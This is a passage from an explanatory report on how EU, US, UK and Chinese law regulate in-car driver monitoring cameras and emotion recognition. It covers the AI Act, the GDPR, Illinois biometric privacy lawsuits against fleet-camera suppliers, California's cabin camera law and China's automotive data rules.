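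The technical rules, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), concern only where the driver looks. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn drivers who look well below the windscreen, for example at their lap, for more than 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

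The regulation also requires drowsiness and distraction systems to work as a closed loop, keep only the data they need and delete it immediately after processing. Third parties must never have access to it. The annexes allow a distraction system to use camera images but not to identify the driver.

These limits apply to the warning systems, not to the camera, so if a carmaker ran separate mood software on the same images, the regulation would not clearly require it to delete the resulting labels. The annexes let carmakers add warnings based on other signs of the driver's behaviour or "cognitive distraction". A carmaker could argue that anger is such a sign, but an anger warning built into the distraction system would have to follow the same deletion rule.

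A car can pass the approval test without showing that its system works for everyone. The test requires only one driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, though the carmaker may choose a driver with any of these features. A test with one driver could not reveal the differences between groups that researchers have found in face-reading software.

### Criticism and the German regulators' response

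German social media users attacked the new requirement under the slogan "Big Brother rides along", according to *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* ("Data protection officials give the all-clear on cameras in cars") (Knauth, 2026). *Worried about Flock cameras?* (Poultney, 2026) called it the "latest privacy nightmare".

Other complaints were about false alarms. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser* ("Digital minder"), a news agency article from July 2026, describes cars that beep when the driver glances at the scenery or looks for a song on the touchscreen. Critics quoted in the article also blame carmakers for moving the heating and radio controls into menus that force drivers to look away from the road.

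The European Commission estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe, which is the basis of the safety case for these systems. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told the news agency that field studies show the systems can improve where drivers look, but that nobody has yet shown that they reduce crashes in real traffic.

A spokesman for Germany's federal data protection commissioner said the rules met data protection requirements insofar as they barred transfers to third parties and required immediate deletion. The data protection authorities of the German states can check compliance, and the federal motor transport authority can test vehicle models and order recalls.

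This reassurance concerned the legal limits on the distraction warning. It was not based on a technical inspection of cars and did not cover emotion recognition. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung article adds that sending the data to the carmaker is also illegal. The regulation doesn't name carmakers, so this conclusion depends more on the closed-loop and deletion requirements than on the ban on third-party access.

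### When emotion data gets extra protection

The GDPR applies to a mood label, accurate or not, if someone could identify the driver it describes, for example through an account or number plate. If the car wrongly records a driver as angry, the driver can ask the company to correct the record, but may find it difficult to prove how they felt.

The GDPR does not list emotion among the special categories of data, which get extra protection. It lists biometric data only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely. For example, a carmaker that used facial measurements only to choose between "stress" and "no stress", as Valergaki and colleagues did, would not be identifying anyone. If it also used the face to work out which family member was driving, it would be processing special category data.

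This complicates personal calibration, which requires the car to identify the driver. Recognising the driver's face would trigger the stricter rules, but letting the driver choose a profile on the screen would not.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it does not require that the data can identify a person. A face scan that estimates mood can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act and still fall outside the GDPR's special categories. The European Commission does not mention this difference on its AI Act help pages, where it describes biometric data as "a special category of personal data" without qualification.

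Emotion data can also qualify if it reveals something about health. Bodily signals are the most likely to do so, because they can point to an illness or a new medicine. Months of "sad" labels might suggest depression, but a single "angry" label reveals almost nothing about health.

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly. In a 2022 case, it held that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation and therefore counted as processing special category data. By the same reasoning, a long mood history could be health data even if the carmaker never looks for an illness. The objection to this approach is that almost any detailed record can reveal something sensitive, so the extra protection could apply to nearly everything.

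A company needs a lawful basis to process any personal data, and for special category data it must also meet one of a short list of exceptions. The only realistic exception for a mood function in a private car is the driver's explicit consent.

### Lawful basis and consent

The GDPR has six lawful bases for using personal data. For the distraction warning, a carmaker can rely on its legal duty to fit one. No law requires mood lighting, so the carmaker would need another basis, most plausibly consent, a contract with the driver or its own legitimate interests.

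A contract covers only processing needed for the service. If a driver orders lighting that responds to mood, the car has to estimate the mood, but the carmaker does not need to keep a year of results. To rely on legitimate interests, the carmaker must weigh its own purpose against the driver's rights, and the driver can object. A carmaker might justify checking a sample of errors this way, but it would find it harder to justify advertising based on a driver's sadness.

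The ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, separately regulates access to devices. Storing information on a user's connected device, or reading information from it, requires consent unless it is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this rule to cars in its 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles. A carmaker that copied mood labels from its cars to improve its software would therefore need consent, even if it had a legitimate interest under the GDPR.

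Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Applied to the mood-adaptive car, these conditions rule out several convenient designs:

- One tick box for all "connected services" would not be specific enough.
- A notice that mentioned "cabin personalisation" but not the analysis of faces would not inform the driver.
- Consent would not be free if refusing it also disabled the drowsiness warning.
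- A driver who agreed with one tap should not have to write a letter to withdraw.

The Board's guidelines also require carmakers to ask for consent separately from the contract to buy or lease the car. According to the guidelines, consent in cars is often of low quality because people may not know their data is being processed and can rarely make detailed choices about it. Consent is especially hard to get from passengers and people who borrow or rent a car, for the practical reasons described in the previous section, and the owner's consent does not cover them.

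The regulators prefer that data be processed inside the car, under the user's control. This reduces the need for consent because the carmaker receives no data. But the GDPR does not apply to individuals' purely personal activities, so a passenger may have no GDPR claim against an owner who uses a mood-detection system that processes data only in the car.

### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

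The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to examples:

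| Example | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car system that detects drowsiness or a sudden health problem | No | These are physical states |
| Counting how often news presenters smile | No | It only records an expression |
| Smartwatch that monitors mood from heart rate or voice | Yes | It infers emotions, even if only the wearer sees them |
| Call-centre software that detects anger in customers' voices | Yes | It infers emotions, even if it does not identify the caller |
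| Game that measures a player's frustration from the face | Yes | It infers emotions to improve the product |

The drowsiness camera in the example analyses facial expressions as well as eye closure and posture, so it falls outside the definition only because of its purpose. The mood-adaptive car is more like the watch, and would count as emotion recognition even if the mood estimate never left the car.

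The draft also covers systems that find an "angry attitude", so a carmaker could not avoid the rules by calling the output an attitude rather than an emotion. But a system can look for an expression without inferring an emotion. Zambrano and colleagues' monitor, described earlier, checks whether a driver is laughing so that it does not mistake narrowed eyes for sleepiness. That check should fall outside the definition because it doesn't need to infer happiness.

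Stress is harder to classify. The Act does not list it as an emotion, but the list gives only examples, and the Commission wants a broad interpretation. A supplier could argue that stress is a physical state like fatigue, especially if the system measures only the pulse. That argument would be weaker if the car used the result to play soothing music.

Systems that infer emotion without biometric data fall outside the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. VEmotion, which uses only the driving context, is a possible example. A system that relied on how a person steers or presses the pedals might be covered, since the European Commission counts typing patterns and gait as biometric data. The GDPR applies to both kinds of system if the results relate to an identifiable driver.

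The Commission's draft refers to "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. It gives limited reliability, specificity and generalisability as key shortcomings, much as Barrett and colleagues did in their 2019 review.

These examples could still change. The European Commission published the guidelines as a consultation draft on 19 May 2026, and there is no sign of a final version. When the Commission adopted separate guidelines on transparency in July, it cited its finished guidelines by document number but gave no number for these. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

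### High-risk duties and their delay

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but imposes extra duties on their providers, the companies that place them on the market. A provider must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. This would be a marked change from Smart Eye's brochures, which give no accuracy figure for emotion recognition.

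A provider can exempt some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, and estimating a driver's mood is probably profiling. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat all emotion recognition as high-risk unless it is banned.

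The duties take effect at different times. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
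| High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a carmaker can sell a mood-adaptive car without meeting the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and bias. Systems on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The delay gives suppliers time to build tests that hardly exist today, but also a reason to launch before the requirements apply.

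### Who must inform people in a private car

The duty to inform falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its authority. According to the Commission's transparency guidelines, the deployer must tell everyone exposed to emotion recognition, including children, that the system is operating, no later than when the exposure begins. The deployer can use a written notice, an icon or a spoken message, and does not have to explain why the system is operating. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, according to *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the European Commission web page that introduces the guidelines.

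The AI Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Someone who turns on mood lighting in their own car therefore has no duty to tell passengers. The carmaker is the provider, and this duty does not apply to providers.

A carmaker could be a deployer as well. The European Commission says that authority over a system means responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it and its outputs are used. This authority does not require technical control. If a carmaker collected mood labels from private cars to choose advertisements, it would be deciding how to use the output, so there would be a strong case for treating it as the deployer. If the software ran entirely inside the car and the owner decided whether to switch it on, probably nobody would have to inform the passengers.

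Whether anyone must tell passengers about an emotion-reading camera can depend on the trip. If the owner is driving for a ride-hailing company, the activity is professional, and either the driver or the company must inform the riders. Neither has to when the owner drives friends privately in the same car. A dealer who lent out a car with such a camera as a business would have to inform the borrower. The woman in the loaned Audi would have been entitled to this notice if the car's camera had read emotions and she had been in the EU.

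In defence of this arrangement, a fully local system creates much less risk than one that uploads data, and the law does not usually regulate what people do with their own devices. But an owner could still use a mood history stored in the car to check up on a partner or teenage child. Carmakers could address much of this problem by showing an icon whenever emotion recognition is on, whether or not the law requires it.

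### An anger alert in a delivery van

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, including a van driver's cab, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover drowsiness alerts, because fatigue is not an emotion. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An employer could argue that an anger alert is a safety measure. In the American road study described earlier, crash risk was much higher when drivers were visibly emotional, and an angry van driver endangers other people too. The Act sets no minimum level of effectiveness for a system to qualify for the exception.

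But the Commission interprets the exception narrowly. Its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices define safety as protecting life and health, not property, and bar employers from using the exception to monitor stress generally. The system must also be necessary and proportionate, which is difficult to show for a device whose alerts would mostly be false. The employer could also reduce risky driving in less intrusive ways, such as limiting the van's speed or setting more realistic delivery times.

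The safety exception is most likely to cover a warning that only the driver hears and that the van does not record. It would be very unlikely to cover a weekly ranking of the angriest drivers sent to their employer, because the system would then be a tool for managing staff. Even the private warning is legally doubtful until someone shows that it prevents crashes.

The ban has no exception for drivers who consent. Under the GDPR, regulators also rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, because refusing could harm the employee's position. The employer would therefore need another lawful basis and would probably have to assess the risks to drivers in advance. National employment law can add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in technology that monitors employees. The regulators' guidelines on connected vehicles do not cover employers who monitor staff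 in company cars.

If the alert did qualify for the safety exception, the employer would be its deployer and would have to inform the driver and anyone else in the cab. The driver would not count as a separate deployer while following the employer's instructions.

Fleet products can also do more than the compulsory camera. Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring* describes Mettis AI, a Spanish company that uses facial recognition to link driving data to the right person. The compulsory distraction warning system is forbidden to identify the driver. That ban does not cover a separate fleet camera, but the GDPR's protection for special category data applies if the camera uses facial recognition. If such a camera also labelled mood, the labels would be attached to a named employee.

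### A mood score for an insurer

The law is clearest about data from the compulsory warnings, which insurers can't have. That prohibition doesn't cover a mood score from separate software, so whether the carmaker can send one to an insurer depends on the GDPR and the device-access rules.

The carmaker would almost certainly need the driver's specific consent before emotion data could be used to set insurance premiums. Consent to mood lighting does not cover this use. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on connected vehicles, a company that collects vehicle data for maintenance similarly may not pass it to motor insurers to create driver profiles unless the user consents.

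For insurance priced by driving behaviour, the Board wants customers to have the option of a policy without tracking, since otherwise their consent would not be free. A large price difference would make that option less realistic. If a mood-tracked policy cost €570 a year, most people could refuse it when the ordinary policy cost €600, but they would have little real choice if it cost €1,200. The GDPR doesn't specify how large a discount can be before consent stops being free.

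The Board also recommends giving the insurer a score instead of detailed driving data. This works well for speed and braking because it hides where the person went. It protects emotion data less because the score would still reveal the person's emotions.

The driver has some protection against an automatic price increase. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. A carmaker's mood score could be treated the same way if it largely determined whether someone got insurance. It is less clear whether a small premium increase would be significant enough. In 2025 the court also held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data.

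The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not motor insurance. Software that infers a driver's mood would still be high-risk as an emotion recognition system. But a motor insurer that only bought the resulting score would not clearly count as a deployer, because it would not control the system. It would be much more likely to count as one if it supplied the emotion recognition app or told the carmaker how to calculate the score.

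These rules don't ban mood-based motor insurance. A company might be able to offer it lawfully if it obtained specific consent, provided a real alternative and let drivers challenge the score. But the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which would still be an obstacle for a score based on such unreliable labels.

### Emotion functions that affect safety

The AI Act mostly leaves AI safety components in vehicles to the separate approval system for cars. In the draft's chapter on regulated products, the European Commission explains that only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in a group of products that includes vehicles. These articles classify the systems, oblige lawmakers to take the Act's requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules, and provide for reviews. They do not include the workplace ban or the duty to inform.

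This arrangement covers an AI system only if it is a safety component, meaning that it has a safety function or its failure would endanger people or property. Comfort functions don't normally qualify, so mood lighting would remain under the AI Act's ordinary rules and become subject to the high-risk duties for emotion recognition in December 2027.

Suppose instead that an automated car slows down when its passenger looks frightened. If the software mistook a yawn for fear on a motorway, the car might brake sharply in front of a lorry. Similarly, the Commission treats lane assistance as a safety component because unexpected steering could cause a collision, even if the carmaker intended the function for comfort. On a literal reading, the fear detector would then be exempt from most of the AI Act because its mistakes could injure someone, while the mood lighting would not be exempt.

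Vehicle approval law would still require the car to be safe, but it has no specific test of whether software recognises fear correctly, or equally well across different groups. The distraction rules require carmakers to minimise false warnings, but even the test under those rules can involve a single driver.

The literal reading may be wrong, because the Act has two separate routes to high-risk status, one for safety components and one for listed uses such as emotion recognition. A system that qualifies by both routes could be partly exempt as a safety component and still subject to the full rules as emotion recognition. The Commission's statement that all emotion recognition is high-risk unless banned supports this interpretation. The purpose of the workplace ban also supports it, since an employer could otherwise easily evade the ban by ordering vans with a factory-fitted anger detector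 that also controlled the brakes.

A carmaker could reply that lawmakers deliberately left vehicles to specialist regulators, who understand braking and steering better than a general AI authority, and that two sets of tests for one component would add cost without making the car safer. This is reasonable for brakes, but vehicle regulators have no comparable experience in judging whether a face shows fear. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law.

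## Law and enforcement outside the European Union

Outside the EU, companies have paid millions of dollars to settle claims over vehicle data, but no public case appears to involve a driver's inferred emotions. Most of the known cases come from the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, so drivers' rights there depend largely on state law.

### Face scans of truck drivers in Illinois

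The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, hand, retina or iris. They must also explain why they want the data and how long they will keep it, and publish a schedule for deleting it. People can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. Land Line, a truckers' magazine, gives the damages as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or wilful one.

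David Karling, who drove for Lily Transportation, used this law to sue Samsara, which supplies cameras to commercial fleets. According to his complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Karling v. Samsara Inc* (2022), Lily installed a camera in his truck in 2021 to watch for fatigue and distraction. A feature called Camera ID also measured his face and compared the measurements with stored data to recognise him. Karling alleged that Samsara kept the data in its cloud and that he had never agreed to this.

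Samsara argued that federal policy on truck safety overrode the Illinois law, that the law burdened trade between states, and that any duty to get consent belonged to the employer. Judge Sara Ellis rejected the third argument, found that the other two needed more evidence, and let the case continue. In 2025 another judge refused to use federal safety law as grounds for dismissing a similar suit against Gemini Motor Transport, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gemini Motor Trucker Advances Suit Over Driver-Monitoring System* (2025).

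In November 2022, a county judge took a different view of the supplier's duty and dismissed the claims in a separate suit against Samsara. The law firm Ogletree reports that Samsara had given its customers a sample consent form and, before activating Camera ID, made them certify twice that their drivers had signed one. The judge held that this was enough.

Samsara agreed to pay $3.95 million to settle Karling's case but denied breaking the law. Under the *Settlement and Release Agreement*, it would also send Illinois customers regular reminders about compliance. A state court gave preliminary approval in June 2025 and scheduled the final hearing for that October, according to *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric*.

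At that point, Karling's claims concerned only face recognition. He had added claims about distraction detection in 2023 but dropped them in 2024. The agreement, however, covers any claim related to video, images or other data from the cameras up to the preliminary approval. That would include claims about emotion analysis of the footage, if anyone had carried it out.

Lytx, which reports identified as the maker of the camera in the loaned Audi, settled a similar case for $4.25 million. About 3,600 drivers were to receive between $650 and $850 each, according to FreightWaves' *Each driver's payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case will be between about*. A federal judge had given final approval by July 2025. Lytx maintained that BIPA did not apply to its technology, according to Milberg's *Final Approval Given to Truckers' $4.25M Lytx BIPA Settlement*.

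Trucking companies that used the cameras have paid much less in total, mainly because they had fewer drivers. Maverick Transportation, a Lytx customer, paid $56,800 for 71 drivers, or $800 each before any deductions, according to Mealey's *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M* (2025). Lily agreed to pay $132,300, with an estimated $463 for each claimant, according to Claim Depot's *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement*. Gemini's $40,000 settlement covering 196 drivers received initial approval in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gemini Motor's $40,000 Biometric-Privacy Deal Gets Initial Nod* (2025). Two drivers also settled with Ryder that year, but Bloomberg Government's *Ryder Drivers Agree to Settle Truck Camera Biometric Data Suit* (2025) notes that other drivers could bring the class claims again.

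Future payments may be smaller because Illinois legislators limited damages to one recovery per person in 2024. The state's Supreme Court had held in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, so a driver scanned at the start of 500 trips could in theory have claimed $500,000 for negligence alone. The limit would reduce that claim to $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

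### Emotion software under the Illinois law

The reported claims in these cases concern face scans, not emotions, but some rulings would help a driver who sued over emotion software. HMD Trucking argued that a scan counts only if a company uses it to identify someone. Land Line reports that the judge disagreed, holding that the scan only has to be capable of identifying a person. The law firm Troutman describes a similar ruling in the case against Maverick. A company that measured a driver's face only to detect anger might therefore need written consent.

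The resulting label has less protection. BIPA covers information derived from a face scan only if someone uses it to identify a person, and a label such as "angry" does not identify anyone. The law's list of biometric identifiers does not include heart rate or skin conductance, so it probably would not cover a steering wheel that inferred stress from the driver's pulse.

Some face-reading systems would be harder to classify. Valergaki and colleagues' stress model separated a person's expression from the shape of their face and used only the expression and head pose. A supplier could argue that expression and head-pose data can't identify anyone, but a driver could reply that the software had to measure the shape of the face to separate it from the expression.

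### Data that stays in the car

Kathleen deGrasse sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), claiming that the driver attention system in her Hyundai Santa Fe scanned her face and eyes without her consent. The system tracked her attention and did not infer emotion. She bought the car in July 2024 and learned that it had an infrared camera when her arm blocked the lens and a warning appeared. The salesperson told her he hadn't known about the camera either. When she tried to switch off the attention warning, the car also disabled cruise control.

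In *DeGrasse v. Hyundai Motor America* (2025), Judge Kennelly dismissed the case because the plaintiff had not alleged that Hyundai ever obtained the data. She had said that a dealer or the police could retrieve it by plugging into the car's computer, but the judge held that being able to access data was not the same as collecting it. Judges on the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, sounded sceptical when they heard her appeal in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (2026). Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row*, reports that one of them suggested the state's top court might need to answer the question. There is no public sign of a decision.

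In August 2026 the same appeals court decided a similar case about phones, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. The plaintiffs complained that Samsung's photo app measured the faces in their pictures and that they could not turn this off. The court held that BIPA applies only if a company has some control over the data, and that supplying the software is not enough. It compared Samsung to the seller of a drawing aid for tracing portraits, who does not control the portraits customers make.

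A carmaker whose emotion software kept all its data in the car could rely on this ruling. The court noted that phone users choose to photograph faces, and DeGrasse could argue that her case differs because a driver monitoring camera films whoever is driving. That might not be enough if she still could not show that Hyundai had any control over the data. The law firm Mayer Brown advises in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) that companies will probably need another defence if they send biometric data to a server or can access it remotely.

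The ruling gives companies a good reason to process data locally, but it also makes secret transfers harder to challenge. A driver must give plausible grounds for believing that a company received data before the court will order it to disclose how its system works. The judges acknowledged that technology companies know far more about their products than customers do, but held that Samsung's statement that it "may collect" biometrics did not show that the app had done so. The broad privacy notices that Mozilla reviewed would therefore do little to help a driver prove what a particular car had sent.

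### California's cabin camera law

California has a law specifically about cameras inside cars, which the state senate passed 36 to 0. *In-vehicle cameras* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2023) explains that people regard the inside of a car as private, much like their home, and may discuss their health or family there.

*In-vehicle cameras* (California Legislature, 2023) requires a dealer selling or leasing a new car with a cabin camera to give the buyer a separate notice in large type and get a signature. Nobody may sell the recordings or use them for advertising. Storing them outside the car or sharing them generally requires the buyer's consent, with exceptions for court orders and for repairing or improving the camera and related safety systems. If the buyer withdraws consent, the company must delete its copies within 30 days. It may not charge people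 more for refusing consent.

These are strong limits on video, but the law does not mention inferences. If a car filmed a face, labelled it "sad" and sent only the label to the manufacturer, no image or recording would leave the car. If the company chose adverts by the label, the ban on using images for advertising might still apply, because the company would have used an image to produce the label. The state's general privacy law covers some inferences, since it treats those used to build a profile of someone as personal information. It usually gives people a right to opt out of the sale of such information, which is weaker than requiring their consent beforehand.

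The law excludes many of the people a cabin camera would film. Passengers and others recorded incidentally are not "users", so they have no say. The law also does not apply to vehicles mainly for commercial use, such as the trucks in the Illinois cases, or to cameras that someone other than the manufacturer installed. If the dealer fitted the camera in the loaned Audi, as Carscoops suspected, this law would not have covered it.

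Only the attorney general or a district attorney, not a driver, can sue under the law. A company that knowingly breaks it can face a penalty of up to $2,500 per vehicle.

### The order against General Motors

The largest known misuse of data from private cars in the US involved driving behaviour and location, not cabin images or emotions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, alleged that General Motors used a misleading process to enrol customers in its OnStar Smart Driver feature and sold their data without consent. The FTC finalised its order in January 2026.

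An order against GM bars the company from giving location or driving behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent, with some exceptions, before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles. The consent requirement would probably cover a mood label uploaded from a GM car, but the five-year ban may not, because it names only location and driving behaviour. Customers can request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it. The order binds only GM and does not require it to compensate drivers.

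States have brought their own cases. California's $12.75 million settlement with GM, described earlier, concerned the sale of the same kind of data. Texas sued GM in August 2024 and the insurer Allstate in January 2025, both over driving data. Captain Compliance's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with GM Over Unauthorized Driver Data Sales* describes continuing action by the Texas attorney general against connected-car companies. California's privacy agency fined Honda about $630,000 in March 2025, partly because the company demanded too much information from people who wanted to opt out of data sales. None of these actions alleged that a carmaker had inferred emotions.

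### Detecting impaired drivers

A 2021 federal law could put more driver sensors in American cars. It requires new cars to have technology that passively monitors driving for signs of impairment, passively detects too much alcohol in the driver's blood, or both. If the technology detects a problem, it must prevent or limit driving. Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports in Reason's *European Cars Are Spying on Their Drivers* (2026) that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) missed its 2024 deadline for the detailed rules and now aims to finish them by 2027. Carmakers would then have more time to comply, so the requirement does not yet apply to cars on sale.

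The quoted requirement does not mention emotion, but "impaired" could be read to include it. Researchers on the SHRP 2 crash study counted visible emotion as impairment, alongside alcohol, drugs and drowsiness. NHTSA would have to decide what the term covers. A definition limited to alcohol, drugs and perhaps fatigue would not require judging a driver's feelings.

In either case, the sensors could overlap with those used for emotion recognition. In June 2026 NHTSA sought comments on a study of a prototype that would combine gaze, heart-rate variability, lane position and time to collision. If the system relied heavily on heart-rate variability, which tends to fall with stress and age, it might classify an anxious or elderly driver as impaired. Including lane position should reduce such errors, because a sober driver is less likely to weave.

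If the technology wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in 1,000, someone who drove twice a day would be unable to use their car normally about once every 16 months. If the errors clustered among people with unusual heart rhythms, some of them would face this much more often.

### The United Kingdom

In October 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations about technology that infers emotions from facial expressions, gaze, heartbeat or skin moisture. Stephen Bonner, then the ICO's deputy commissioner, said such systems "may not work yet, or indeed ever". He also said the regulator had yet to see one that met data protection requirements, and warned of discrimination.

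The ICO's warning did not ban emotion recognition, and its later guidance has left much of the question open. Its 2024 guidance on biometric data mainly covers identifying people. As under the GDPR, a face scan used only to estimate mood does not get extra protection as biometric data. In its 2025 strategy for AI and biometrics, the ICO promised to hold systems that infer emotions from people's bodies or behaviour to a high standard.

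British law treats a driver's mood label much as the GDPR does, including the duty to keep it accurate, but Britain has no equivalent of the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. In 2025 Parliament also relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions that don't use special category data, which could make it easier for an insurer to use a mood score.

UK drivers can complain to the ICO or go to court for compensation, including for distress. Group claims are difficult. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked one against Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users, holding that each person would have to show damage. An Illinois driver can claim a fixed sum without showing damage. No public ICO penalty appears to concern emotion recognition in a car.

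### China

China's rules are the most specific to cars. The *Several Provisions on Automotive Data Security Management (Trial)*, which five government bodies issued in 2021, encourage companies to process data inside the car unless they need to send it elsewhere. They also encourage making no collection the default on every trip unless the driver chooses otherwise. Under this default, a driver who switched on mood detection for one trip would not be agreeing to it for later trips unless they had saved that setting.

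Stricter duties apply to sensitive personal information, which includes audio, video, images and biometric features. The company must get people's separate consent, show when it is collecting the data and give them an easy way to stop it. If someone asks the company to delete the data, it must do so within ten working days. The rules protect passengers as well as drivers, although the driver controls the default setting.

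Under the Chinese rule, a company may collect biometric features such as the face or heart rhythm only to make driving safer, and only if this is truly necessary. Neither the Illinois law nor California's camera law covers heart rhythm. Mood lighting based on the driver's pulse would be hard to justify under the Chinese rule. A carmaker might argue that calming the driver prevents crashes, but it would need better evidence than researchers have produced so far. It could also argue that reading an expression does not involve the features the rule protects, since the Chinese term refers to biometric recognition.

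Chinese testers have checked whether cars comply with some of these rules. In April 2024 an industry association and the national cybersecurity emergency centre announced that 76 models from six companies, including BYD, Tesla and NIO, had met four data requirements. Two of the requirements were that cars not collect cabin data by default and that they process cabin data in the vehicle. The tests were voluntary and covered data handling, not whether any car inferred emotions or how accurately it did so.

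People in China can also sue under the country's general privacy law. If a company's use of their data harmed them, the company must prove that it was not at fault. This is easier for drivers than proving how the company's software works.

### The same mood label under different laws

The table shows how each set of rules would treat an emotion inferred from a driver's face.

| Rules | Is the inferred emotion covered? | Who must agree? | What can the individual do? |
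|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law | No, but the face scan behind it may be | The person scanned, in writing | Sue for $1,000 or $5,000 |
| California camera law | Not named; it covers images and recordings | The buyer or lessee | Withdraw consent, but not sue |
| FTC order against GM | Not named; probably covered as vehicle data | The GM customer | Request a copy or deletion |
| UK data protection law | Yes, as personal data | The driver, if the company relies on consent | Complain to the ICO or sue for compensation |
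| Chinese car data rules and privacy law | Not named; covered as personal data | Each person whose sensitive data the company collects | Demand deletion, complain or sue |

Unlike the EU's AI Act, none of these rules names emotion recognition. The difference would matter most to employees. The EU would almost certainly prohibit a camera that sent managers a weekly report on drivers' moods. In Illinois, a trucking company could use such a camera if its drivers signed a release, and the law allows the company to make signing a condition of the job, as the court in Karling's case noted. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), from EPIC, an American privacy group, calls for a ban on emotion recognition in every setting.
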